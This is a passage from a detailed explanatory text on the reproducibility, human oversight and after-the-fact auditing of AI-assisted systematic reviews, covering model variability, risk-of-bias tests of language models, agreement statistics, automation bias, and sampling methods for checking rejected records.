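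These figures imply that about 246 of the eligible studies were kept by both runs. Together the runs found about 275, or 87%, and both missed about 40. The correlation between their misses is about 0.68 under the earlier formula for two screeners, compared with roughly 0.06 for the volunteers in the crowd trial. A second run therefore recovers some studies, but far fewer than a second independent screener with the same miss rate would. The estimate is rough because people read the full text of a record only if at least one of four chosen screeners had kept it. The first GPT-5.4 run was one of those four and the second was not, so the count may omit eligible studies that only the second run kept.

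### Why the results change

**Random sampling.** A language model calculates a score *z* for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The model then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "include" a 60% chance and "exclude" 40%. Two runs will disagree 48% of the time. At 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model always chooses "include". If the model gives one answer a 99% chance, two runs disagree only 2% of the time, so most of the changes affect borderline abstracts. A model that writes out its reasoning first can vary more, since a different word early on may lead to a different conclusion.

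Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words, but rounding can still make the output vary. Computers round the result of each sum, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.00 if it adds from left to right and 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. A model performs billions of such sums, and a provider's servers may group them differently depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Some vendors let users fix the random seed, the number from which the random choices start, but Staudinger and colleagues point out that even this doesn't guarantee identical output.

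Vendors can change a model without changing the product's name. The researchers in the gaze study used ordinary web interfaces and could not see the full model version behind any run. The effect of an update is hard to predict. In query tests by Staudinger and colleagues, the same prompt produced queries that found 15% of the relevant studies in one dataset with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and 3% with the January 2024 version. In another dataset, the two versions found 24% and 26%.

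Once a vendor withdraws a model, anyone repeating a review that used it has to substitute another. This is harder when the original model was poorly recorded. The paper on the 2023 query experiment named its model only as "ChatGPT", and Staudinger and colleagues inferred that this meant GPT-3.5 because the paper's submission deadline fell before GPT-4's release. A substitute will also make some different decisions. When Huotala and colleagues compared models on a sample of software engineering records, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement. Most of the disagreement was in pairs that included GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, older models of the kind a later team is most likely to have to replace.

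**Changing indexes.** Search results also depend on the collection being searched, and outsiders may be unable to tell what has changed in a commercial product. In an April 2023 test, Elicit found three of the 17 studies in one review. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* later found that Elicit's sensitivity ranged from 24% to 67% across four other reviews. Elicit may have improved, or the later reviews may have been easier, but nobody can check by running the 2023 version on the later reviews.

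Repeating a search can give different results even when no AI is involved. *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients* reports that the same person, using the same filters on public trial registers, got different numbers of studies from two searches within five minutes. *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* argues that the companies running search platforms need to work with researchers to fix such problems, and predicts that automated reviews will make them worse.

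Small changes in the wording or format of a request can affect the results more than chance does. For one review of thyroid cancer, Staudinger and colleagues kept the seed fixed and the temperature at zero but varied the version of GPT-3.5 and the format of its answer. The resulting queries retrieved between 3 and 370 records. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible studies when the researchers supplied the records in files of about 100, but 67% when they supplied all 1,131 at once. This effect varies by model. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), grouping the records changed the decisions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, more than those of GPT-5-mini.

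### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Helps with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, dated model version | Silent updates | Random choices, rounding, and retirement by the vendor |
| An open-weight model on the team's own computers | Silent updates and retirement; also rounding, if the hardware and software stay the same | Random choices, unless the temperature is zero; changing indexes |
| Stored outputs and search results | Checking past work after a model or index has changed | All the causes of variation in a new run |
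| Several runs with a vote | Random choices and rounding | Errors the model makes every time, updates, changing indexes |

None of these makes a model less sensitive to wording. Publishing the full instructions, including how many records the team submitted at a time, lets others reuse them. A team has to try several wordings to find out how much the wording matters.

Majority voting across repeated runs reinforces whichever decision the model makes more often, even if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of keeping a relevant abstract on each run. A majority vote of three independent runs raises that chance to 65%. But if the chance on each run is only 40%, the vote lowers it to 35%, so the results become more repeatable while the study becomes more likely to be missed. A team most concerned about missing studies should keep any record that at least one run keeps. With three runs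 at 40%, this rule would keep the abstract 78% of the time, although it would also let through more irrelevant records.

Repeated runs also measure only the variation that occurs during the testing period. Cochrane's CESAR trial runs each automated task ten times in a day, which should reveal the effects of random choices and rounding but won't show how results change when the vendor updates the model a month later.

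### Can a log replace repetition?

A review team could argue that it doesn't need to repeat an AI's work exactly if it keeps a log of every decision. Nobody expects two people to repeat 10,000 screening decisions perfectly, and most human reviews leave much less to inspect. Hamilton and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of reviewers share their data when no policy requires it. They also think the original reviewers' extracted data would have helped them resolve some of the discrepancies they found.

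A log also remains usable when the model is no longer available. The gaze researchers published their instructions, input records, decisions and analysis code. GPT-5.4 might not give the same answers again, but anyone can recalculate their results from the stored decisions. This provides much of the second kind of reproducibility, in which another team follows the report and gets the same result.

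A log of one run doesn't show whether another run would agree. In the worked example, the first run's log would record that the model rejected trial 7, with a plausible reason. That entry would look the same whether the model would reject the trial every time or reverse its decision on the next attempt. In the gaze test, 94 of the 1,131 decisions changed when the researchers repeated the run, and nobody could have identified those 94 with certainty from the first log alone.

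An overseer can reasonably ask for both a log and a second run, because repeating a machine's work takes little effort. People can then read the records on which the runs disagree. In the gaze review, checking those 94 records, about 8% of the total, would have raised sensitivity from about 83% to 87%. It would not have recovered the 40 or so eligible studies that both runs rejected. The team would need another way to look for those, such as having people screen a sample of the records that both runs rejected.

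Reviews that use the same model can also agree without confirming one another, as with the shared extraction errors described earlier. If the York and Oregon teams had both relied on the same model, readers might never have learned that the conclusion about the bone-growth protein depended on whether to pool the surgical techniques. Hamilton and colleagues call for studies of how well AI-supported reviews replicate. To test the third kind of reproducibility, those studies will need teams that choose their own models and write their own instructions, as well as repeated runs of one system.

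## Which judgements still need a person?

The York and Oregon teams had the same patient data and disagreed about whether to pool surgical techniques. Nobody can show that either team was wrong, so nobody can measure how often an AI system would make that choice correctly. The same is true of several other decisions in a systematic review.

Review teams have three reasons to keep a person in charge of a judgement. Tests may show that AI does the task worse than trained people. There may be no agreed right answer, so no test can settle who does it better. Or the people affected by the decision may need someone they can question and hold responsible. Only the first reason is sure to weaken as models improve. Reviewers can reduce their disagreements by writing clearer rules, but they have to agree on those rules themselves. A model also can't be accountable to a patient, even if it is perfectly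 accurate.

| Judgement | What software can do | Why keep a person |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Suggest populations, outcomes and synonyms | No agreed answer; accountability |
| Borderline eligibility | Apply clear criteria and flag doubtful records | Measured weakness in some reviews; no agreed answer if the criteria are vague |
| Risk of bias | Find relevant passages and apply the rating rules | Measured weakness; trained people also disagree |
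| Combining studies | Run the calculations | No agreed answer |
| Untrustworthy trials | Look up retractions and test for impossible numbers | Answers are often unknown; accountability for an accusation |
| Certainty of evidence | Draft the table and apply stated thresholds | No agreed answer on where to set the thresholds |
| Recommendations | Assemble the evidence | Values differ; accountability |

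### The question and the borderline cases

The falls team has to decide whether its main outcome is the number of people who fall, the number of falls or the number of fractures. A language model can list these options in seconds. The choice depends on who will use the review, since a hospital manager may care most about fractures and an older person about being able to go out without fear. There is no correct answer to check the choice against, and the team has to defend it.

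Checking whether the later steps fit the question is easier. *When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, 2026) describes a doctoral student who used a commercial AI tool for much of a review on emergency stroke imaging. The student finished in about two days and included 59 studies. The supervisor found that the search did not match the concepts in the review's question and asked a librarian to redo it. This is one anecdote, and the supervisor could not tell how many studies the first search had missed.

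Borderline eligibility decisions are hard partly because of how the protocol is worded. If it doesn't say whether sheltered housing counts as living at home, two competent reviewers can disagree, and the team should settle the rule before calling either of them wrong. But in the software engineering tests described earlier, clearer criteria often made the models agree with one another without making them correct. It makes sense for people to rule on the first few doubtful cases and for the model to apply each ruling to the remaining records, with a person checking a sample.

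### Rating risk of bias

Risk of bias is the judgement researchers have tested most, and all three reasons apply to it. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, has 22 "signalling questions" across the five areas listed in the first section. Reviewers answer each one on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information". Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area, and the overall rating is usually as bad as the worst area. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) say in *ROBOTO2* that a trained reviewer needs at least 30 minutes per trial. Two reviewers would spend at least 40 hours between them on the 40 falls trials.

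Some of the questions are factual, such as whether the order of assignment was random. Others require inference. If a fifth of the participants in a falls trial stopped returning their diaries, the reviewer has to judge whether they stopped because they had fallen, since the article rarely gives the reason.

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 test of an early language model on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. The model received each article, plus a shortened protocol or register entry if one existed. Its instructions explained the RoB 2 rules without naming the tool, to make it less likely to draw on published ratings. The team ran the model three times on each trial and used the most common rating.

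Claude 2's overall rating matched Cochrane's for 41 of the 100 trials. Cohen's kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was also far too lenient. In *Claude 2 for RoB 2 assessment*, the article's supplement, Eisele-Metzger and Lieberum report a sensitivity of 5% for high-risk trials. The published figures imply that Cochrane rated about 22 trials as high risk and that Claude found one of them.

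The team also reread the articles behind the 18 sharpest disagreements, in which one side had rated an area low risk and the other high. It agreed with Cochrane in six cases and never agreed with Claude. In the other 12 it would have chosen the middle rating, so it thought Cochrane's published rating was wrong in two-thirds of the 18 cases.

### Are human ratings a fair standard?

In a letter to the journal, a reader argued that a kappa of 0.22 could reflect inconsistent human ratings as much as a poor model. The reader cited a comparison in which Cochrane's ratings and an outside panel's agreed hardly better than chance (0.02), and suggested that the consensus of an expert panel that had tested its rules beforehand would be a fairer standard. The reader also pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers could consult more documents than Claude could. The researchers replied that their article had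 already discussed the imperfect standard, that a panel would take much more time and money, and that Cochrane's ratings were the best feasible choice.

The objection is right about the kappa, since even an ideal assessor would have a low kappa against erratic ratings. But erratic human ratings can't easily explain why Claude found only one of 22 high-risk trials, or why the team never sided with Claude after rereading the articles.

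Other evidence confirms that people disagree about risk of bias. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates of agreement between human assessors, ranging from 16% to 81%. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers rated 46 trials from scratch, and their consensus ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's ratings of the same trials.

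Topic-specific instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues describe two studies by one research group, each with four raters. In the first, the raters assessed trials on unrelated topics and reached a kappa of 0.16. In the second, the trials shared a topic, and the raters began with a practice round in which their kappa was −0.15, worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for that topic and reached 0.42. The instructions specified how to apply the general guidance to those trials. People have to write such rules, but a model could then follow them, and a test comparing the two would be fairer if both had the same instructions.

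### Newer models

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, made the comparison that the Claude study lacked. They had three reviewers rate 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses without seeing the original ratings, and had ChatGPT-o3, a model from spring 2025, rate the same trials.

| Overall ratings compared | Same rating | Kappa |
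|---|---|---|
| Original authors and new panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and new panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and original authors | 36% | 0.14 |

The model agreed less with the panel and with the original authors than those two groups agreed with each other, though with 50 trials the confidence intervals overlap widely. It rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the original authors. The panel rated only five of those 17 as high risk.

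Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models from the same period on 100 trials and found kappas between 0.06 and 0.13 for RoB 2. They describe this as close to the 0.15 to 0.20 typical of people. When a second researcher repeated the assessments with the same models, the kappa between each model's two sets of ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52.

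Results have been better in some settings. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports a kappa of 0.43 for a set of trials in newborns. In 2024, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* reported substantial accuracy with a modified version of Cochrane's older tool, taking about a minute per trial. That test covered 30 trials, and the models chose between only two ratings.

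Different models err in different directions. Claude 2 missed nearly all the high-risk trials, while ChatGPT-o3 rated more trials as high risk than people did. In the ROBOTO2 project, GPT-3.5 on its own rated 101 of 276 children's trials as high risk, compared with 47 for people using its suggestions. Changing models could therefore make the same evidence look better or worse, so a team can't correct AI ratings with a fixed rule such as "assume they are too harsh".

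In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (September 2026), Huang, Tang and colleagues examined whether ten models follow RoB 2's rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised when a follow-up question applied 98.9% of the time, but only 45% of its assessments were consistent from the first answer to the final rating. Most of the inconsistency came from assessing departures from the assigned treatment, where the model's rating matched the one its own answers implied only 58% of the time.

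This collapse, which Huang and colleagues call catastrophic, is the easiest weakness to fix, because ordinary software can apply the flowcharts without error, as ROBOTO2 does. The model then only has to answer the questions, which is the harder problem. In a separate test with the older tool, the models quoted nearly the same passage as the experts and still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases. The researchers also classed 32% to 48% of all ratings as "blind guesses", meaning that the rating was right but the quotation differed from the expert's. That label is too harsh if an article supports a rating in more than one place, and Chintalapati and colleagues suspect that their own annotators left relevant passages unmarked.

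### Why one statistic gives 0.29 and another 0.91

otto-SR's score looks very high compared with these results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.98 for RoB 2, in a test that covered 345 studies from 12 reviews and three rating tools. Agreement was 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, used for non-randomised studies, and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, used for studies of diagnostic tests. The statistic was Gwet's AC2, which can differ greatly from kappa.

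Suppose two raters each assess 100 trials as either low or high risk:

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: high | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 trials. Both statistics then subtract the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, from the observed agreement, Pₒ:

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa uses the agreement two people would reach if each assigned ratings at random in their usual proportions. Each rater here says "low" 94% of the time, so Pₑ = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is 0.29. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and that these are few when nearly all ratings fall in one category. For two categories, Pₑ = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, and AC1 is 0.91. AC2 adds partial credit to AC1 for near misses, such as when one rater says "some concerns" and the other says "high risk".

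Both results are calculated correctly. Gandhi and colleagues used AC2 alongside kappa because kappa can be very low when people agree on nearly everything and one rating is rare. But AC1 can be high even when a rater does badly on the rare rating. If rater B had called all 100 trials low risk, B would have missed all six of A's high-risk trials. Kappa would fall to 0, while AC1 would rise to 0.94.

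The gap between kappa and AC2 appears in real data too. For departures from the assigned treatment, the kappa between ChatGPT-o3 and Gandhi's panel was 0.03, yet every AC2 value for a pair of raters in a single area was at least 0.56. For the overall ratings, which were spread more evenly, kappa and AC2 were much closer, at 0.23 and 0.33.

The choice of statistic can't fully explain otto-SR's result, because Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated AC2 and got only 0.17 to 0.45 for their four models. An AC2 of 0.98 means the ratings matched almost completely, after partial credit. But if a sample had 98 low-risk trials and two high-risk ones, a program that rated everything low risk would also score 0.98. The preprint's abstract gives no count of high-risk trials and no kappa. It reports human scores for screening and extraction, but not for this task.

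The reference standard may also have raised the system's score. The otto-SR team built it by blinded adjudication of the original ratings, as it did for data extraction. That removes some human mistakes, but if an adjudicator accepts any defensible rating, a model will score higher than it would against someone who rated the trial independently. An overseer should ask for the full table of ratings, which shows how many high-risk trials the system found.

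### Deciding whether to combine studies

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* confirms that general-purpose models can carry out the calculations in a meta-analysis, but a person still needs to judge first whether the trials should be combined. The falls trials might include ten weeks of tai chi and a year of strength training. Whether one average for both is meaningful depends on what a clinician would do with it. A measure of how much the results vary can inform that decision, but trials can have similar results and still be too different to combine.

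AI can make the choice of grouping less consequential, because software can run every reasonable grouping in minutes and the team can publish all the results. If York and Oregon had each done this, readers of either review could have seen both results. Someone would still have had to decide which result to put in the abstract.

### Retracted and fabricated trials

Risk-of-bias tools assume that a trial took place as its authors described it. Someone who invents a trial can also invent a description of sound methods, and a reviewer or model that follows RoB 2 correctly will then rate the trial as low risk.

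In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted trials, most of them retracted over problems with their data, and 847 reviews that had included at least one in a meta-analysis. Removing the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% and statistical significance in 16.0%. The results of small meta-analyses were the most likely to change. Reviews with seriously distorted conclusions had contributed to 157 guideline documents.

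Finding retractions is a job for software, because the right answer can be looked up in a database. Of the 847 reviews, 324 were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a lookup on the day of publication would have caught the retraction. The other 523 were published before any of their trials were retracted and would have needed repeated checks afterwards. A review team will rarely do these, but a program can run them every night.

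Fabrication is much harder to catch when nobody has exposed it. Software can check the arithmetic in every trial. For example, if 20 people each report a whole number of falls, their average can't be 1.23, because the total would be 24.6. But an impossible number may be a typing error, and carefully fabricated data will pass. Detectors are also hard to test, because any undetected fake in the test set is labelled genuine. Excluding a trial as untrustworthy amounts to an accusation against named researchers, so a person should write to them, consider the reply and take responsibility for the decision. If doubt remains, the team can report the result with and without the trial.

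### Certainty and recommendations

GRADE requires judgement, even though its steps look like a calculation. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for the five kinds of problem listed earlier, or occasionally raise it, for example when an effect is very large. A language model can fill in the table convincingly. In the stroke review, Salehi-Pourmehr and colleagues found a professional-looking table with no clear reasoning behind its ratings, and the student had not done the risk-of-bias assessment the ratings should have been based on.

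Choosing the thresholds requires judgement. In the two-trial example from the section on whole reviews, the combined risk ratio was 0.94, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.05. If 400 in 1,000 people would fall without exercise, the true effect could be anywhere from 60 fewer people falling to 20 more. Whether this range is too imprecise depends on how many prevented falls would justify the classes. There is no correct number for a model to find, but a team can choose one in advance and let software apply it.

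Errors in earlier judgements also affect later ones. A model that rates sound trials as being at high risk of bias could lead the team to lower the certainty of the evidence from high to moderate, even if everyone applied GRADE correctly.

Recommendations depend on more than the evidence in a review. With the same evidence on falls, one guideline panel might recommend classes because they are cheap and sociable, while another might prefer to spend the money on home safety. Patients and taxpayers can reasonably expect to know who made that choice and why. Some AI systems are also still weak at the technical steps that inform a recommendation. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* discusses Quicker, an AI system that drafts guideline evidence in 20 to 40 minutes. Its extraction of numerical data was only about 72% precise, and its risk-of-bias ratings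 agreed poorly with those of guideline panels.

### Does human checking work?

Having a person check a machine's judgement may be much less valuable than having the person make the judgement themselves. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which 977 students, graduates and professionals screened abstracts, some accompanied by an AI appraisal. The appraisals consistently biased people's decisions. Journal prestige had little influence, apart from leading people to include some irrelevant abstracts. A person who has seen the model's verdict is therefore a weaker second screener than one who has not.

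Experience may not prevent automation bias. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms. When the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists reading without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with ten readers from the British screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. These specialists were doing their usual work, though reading an image is unlike reading an article, and the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic.

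Forcing people to engage can have the opposite effect. In *Bias in the loop*, people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, possibly because the extra work discouraged them from looking for errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

ROBOTO2's users replaced 42% of the model's answers on risk of bias, so they were not passive. But Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure how far the suggestions influenced the answers that people kept. Agreement between two assessors who both used the tool on the same 20 trials was still low, with a kappa of only 0.40. The model, GPT-3.5, was weak enough to keep people alert, and they may check a better model less carefully.

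Careful checking also uses up the time that AI saves, as the data extraction trials showed. ROBOTO2's assessors said they spent the saved time finding and judging evidence. This may have improved the ratings, but nobody measured this. For Quicker, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* concedes that checking everything would cancel the speed advantage. It proposes a short list of targets instead, such as borderline studies, the main outcomes of influential trials, and ratings for missing data. A team would also need to check some randomly chosen items, because checking only known weaknesses won't reveal new ones.

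People who check a review also need to know how to do one. The supervisor of the stroke review recognised a poor search after years of conducting and teaching reviews, but a student who delegates every search may never learn to do so. This risk is plausible, though none of the tests described here followed reviewers long enough to measure a loss of skill.

### Should people be removed where they lower accuracy?

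The requirement from Gartlehner and colleagues that a person verify every AI output in a rapid review assumes that verification improves the output. It may not. Let *a* be the share of items the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. Accuracy after checking is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Checking improves accuracy only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and w is the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. Suppose the checker corrects half the errors and spoils 3% of the correct answers. If the AI is 90% accurate, checking 1,000 items fixes 50 and spoils 27, so accuracy rises to 92.3%. If the AI is 99% accurate, the same checker fixes five and spoils about 30, so accuracy falls to 96.5%. A checker who was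 once useful can therefore start to lower accuracy as models improve. The case for removing that person is strong when the task has a clear right answer, such as looking up retractions or copying a number from a table.

One reply is that teams can change how people check before they abandon checking. In screening, they can let the checker restore rejected records but not reject any more, so that a checker's mistake adds reading time but never loses a study. In data extraction, they can require the checker to cite the table or page that justifies each change, which should make *w* very small. The errors may also differ in importance, since thirty spoiled enrolment dates would do less harm than five reversed treatment effects.

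There is also little evidence for removing the person from systematic reviews. The *Annals* trial didn't score the model's uncorrected output. Cochrane's CESAR trial also tests full automation, so it could provide the missing comparison.

The argument for removal doesn't apply to judgements without an agreed answer, because *a* has no definite value. If a reviewer overrules ChatGPT-o3 on a trial's risk of bias, the change may count as a correction when judged by the ratings of Gandhi's panel, but as a mistake when judged by those of the original authors. For these judgements, the order of work matters more than the number of checkers. The falls team could have one person rate all 40 trials before seeing the model's ratings, then have a second person settle the differences by going back to the articles. This would give up some of the time savings, but the first reviewer's ratings would be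 independent of the model's.

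## How can an AI-assisted review be audited after the fact?

A guideline panel has to decide whether to base its advice on a finished review of exercise and falls that it took no part in. A language model screened 10,000 records for the review and rejected 9,500, which no person then read. The review includes 40 trials. How much the panel can check depends mostly on what documentation of the work the review team kept.

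### The records an auditor needs

The panel should ask the team for:

- the name and exact version of each tool, with the dates of use
- the full instructions, including earlier drafts and the number of records submitted at a time
- every decision the tool made, with its reason
- every decision that a person changed
- the records used to validate the tool, with the human decisions on them

The panel can use the version and instructions to repeat part of the work if the model is still available. The list of decisions lets it examine the rejections without running the search again, which often returns a different set of records. The human changes help show whether anyone was checking. If a person supposedly reviewed thousands of decisions and altered none, the panel should ask how the review was done. The validation data let the panel recalculate the tool's sensitivity.

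Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, propose scoring a review's disclosure of AI use on six items: the tool, its version or date, the stages at which the team used it, the prompts or settings, the human oversight, and data protection and ethics. A team could get full marks without releasing any screening decisions or validation data. Jay and colleagues will use this score in a comparison of AI-assisted and traditional reviews, with results due in 2027. They plan to count reviews that used Covidence as traditional, even though Covidence uses machine-learning ranking by default, so the traditional group will probably include some AI-assisted reviews.

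### What teams disclose

Three recent AI-assisted reviews kept quite different records. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract data from 220 meta-analyses and rate their quality. *Nanofeatured Titanium Surfaces for Dental Implants* (Șerbănescu, Perieanu and colleagues, 2025) used Elicit to find additional records and ChatGPT to draft routine text. *Defining and modeling ‘cure’ in early-stage melanoma* (Wehler, Sander and colleagues, 2026) used Nested Knowledge's model to help screen 49,963 records.

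| | Lloyd and colleagues | Șerbănescu and colleagues | Wehler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Exact model version and dates | Product names, "ChatGPT 5.0" | Product name |
| Instructions | Published, with notes on revisions | Archived with timestamps | Settings in an appendix |
| Decisions | Extracted data published for all 220 | People made every eligibility decision | Reason coded for each exclusion |
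| Human changes | Original summaries published, major edits listed | Two people edited all AI-written text | "Continuous oversight" |
| Validation | Two people checked 25 of the 220 | Line-by-line checks of AI-written text | Target for ranking accuracy |

The eating disorder review is the easiest to audit. In the 25 meta-analyses that people checked, the model got 998 of 1,075 data fields right, or 92.8%. At the same error rate, the other 195 would contain about 600 wrong fields. The team had decided to rely on the model if it was at least 90% accurate. However, the team registered the study only afterwards, explaining that such a new use of AI required changes along the way. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the team chose the 90% threshold before seeing the results.

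The panel can make some checks from the published article alone. Șerbănescu and colleagues report reading 357 full texts, excluding 331 and including 25, which leaves one unaccounted for. Their reasons for exclusion add up to 354, not 331. Both discrepancies may be innocent, since two articles can describe one study and an article can fail on more than one criterion, but the panel should ask about them. The article also shows that the Elicit search supplied 476 of the 1,171 records, more than any of the three conventional databases, and the panel could not repeat that search by pasting a query into a database.

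For the melanoma review, two people screened 50 records to train the model, which the team then refined as screening went on. Only 50 articles from the database search passed full-text screening, so a random batch of 50 records would have had about a 5% chance of containing even one of them. The team's target for the model was an AUC of at least 0.98, which means ranking a relevant record above an irrelevant one 98% of the time. At that threshold, with almost 50,000 irrelevant records, the average relevant record would have about 1,000 irrelevant ones above it. An auditor would therefore need to know how far down the list people read, which the article's main text doesn't specify.

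Bastounis and colleagues examined 188 reviews with a formal AI statement. Two reported their prompts, and two others described in general terms what the language model did. The statements about human validation were nearly identical across reviews, which suggests that authors were copying standard wording. The survey can't show how often authors who use AI disclose it, because it covered only those who had.

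A panel also can't assume that a review without a statement was done by hand. Only one of the 2,271 reviews that Scotti and colleagues examined stated that its team had not used machine learning. In 96 of the reviews, software had excluded records that nobody had read, and seven of these reviews discussed the possible biases or limitations of doing so. Thomas and Hair advise authors to use the review's limitations section to consider the possible impact of AI errors.

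Journals are partly responsible, because several ask only whether authors used AI. Aldawsari (2026) objects in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that a yes-or-no statement doesn't distinguish help with grammar from uses that affect the findings, and proposes requiring more detail as the risk rises. For a systematic review, that could mean one line about proofreading but a complete decision log for screening.

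### Sampling the rejected records

If the team kept its list of rejections, the panel can read a random sample of them. Suppose it reads 300 of the 9,500 and none is relevant. The highest share of relevant records *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 1%, so the model could have rejected as many as 95 relevant studies. The review includes only 40, so its screening sensitivity could be as low as 30%.

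The calculation for stopping early on a ranked list also works here. To rule out more than *m* missed studies, the panel has to read a fraction *f* of the rejections:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/(m + 1))

For *m* = 2, this is again 63%. The table shows what the panel could conclude if it found nothing relevant in samples of different sizes, assuming each record takes 30 seconds to check.

| Rejections read | Hours | Most studies that could be missing | Lowest sensitivity |
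|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 95 | 30% |
| 670 | 6 | 40 | 50% |
| 1,260 | 11 | 20 | 67% |
| 2,260 | 19 | 10 | 80% |
| 3,730 | 31 | 5 | 89% |
| 6,000 | 50 | 2 | 95% |

Even the last row holds only if the panel's reader recognises every relevant abstract. If the reader catches 86.6% of them, as single screeners did in the crowd trial, the panel has to read more of the rejections, 73% or about 6,900.

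A small sample can still reveal very large losses. If the model had rejected 100 relevant studies, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them 96% of the time. But the losses are usually smaller. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports a sensitivity of 87.8% to 95.8% for AI-assisted screening, so a review that includes 40 studies has probably lost between two and six. A sample of 300 has only a 6% to 18% chance of containing at least one of those. If the panel finds none, it has learned little about whether the screening was good or merely average.

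If the panel finds a relevant study among the 300, the team should add it to the review, find out why the model rejected it, and screen the records again. One in 300 implies about 32 missed studies among the 9,500, with a 95% confidence interval from one to about 175.

### Cheaper checks

Few panels will spend 50 hours on one review. Several quicker checks can find particular kinds of error, but none can show that the review is complete.

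The quickest check is to search the model's stated reasons for rejecting papers. If the protocol counts sheltered housing as living at home, the panel can search the log for "sheltered" and read every rejection that mentions it. This can expose a repeated misreading in minutes. But it only finds mistakes the panel thinks to look for, and it is almost useless if the model gave vague reasons, such as "wrong population" in 9,500 entries.

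The panel can also plant studies it knows are relevant. It mixes, say, 20 eligible trials into a batch of other records and runs the original model with the original instructions. If the model keeps all 20, the lower bound on its sensitivity is still only 86%. People also tend to plant famous trials with clear abstracts, which the model may have seen in training. The panel can make the test harder by rewriting the abstracts in vaguer language. But if the vendor has replaced the model since the review, the test measures the new model. It's therefore better for the review team to plant the studies during the original screening and report whether the model kept them.

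An earlier review of the same question gives auditors a list of relevant studies to check against. Suppose a 2022 review included 30 trials that meet the current criteria, and the new review includes 27 of them. The decision log should show whether the search failed to retrieve the other three or the model rejected them. A complete match may only mean that the team took studies directly from the earlier review, in which case the comparison doesn't test the AI. The comparison also can't show whether the AI missed trials published since 2022, which are the main reason for doing a new review.

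Following citations can find studies that the search never retrieved, which rereading the rejected records cannot do. The panel checks the 40 trials' reference lists and any later articles that cite the trials. In the melanoma project, Wehler and colleagues found 50 articles through databases and six more through citations and hand-searching. Their search had missed all six because of the subject terms the database had assigned to them. Citation checks are weaker for recent trials, which few people have had time to cite. Authors may also cite trials with disappointing results less often, and missing those trials would make exercise look more effective than it is.

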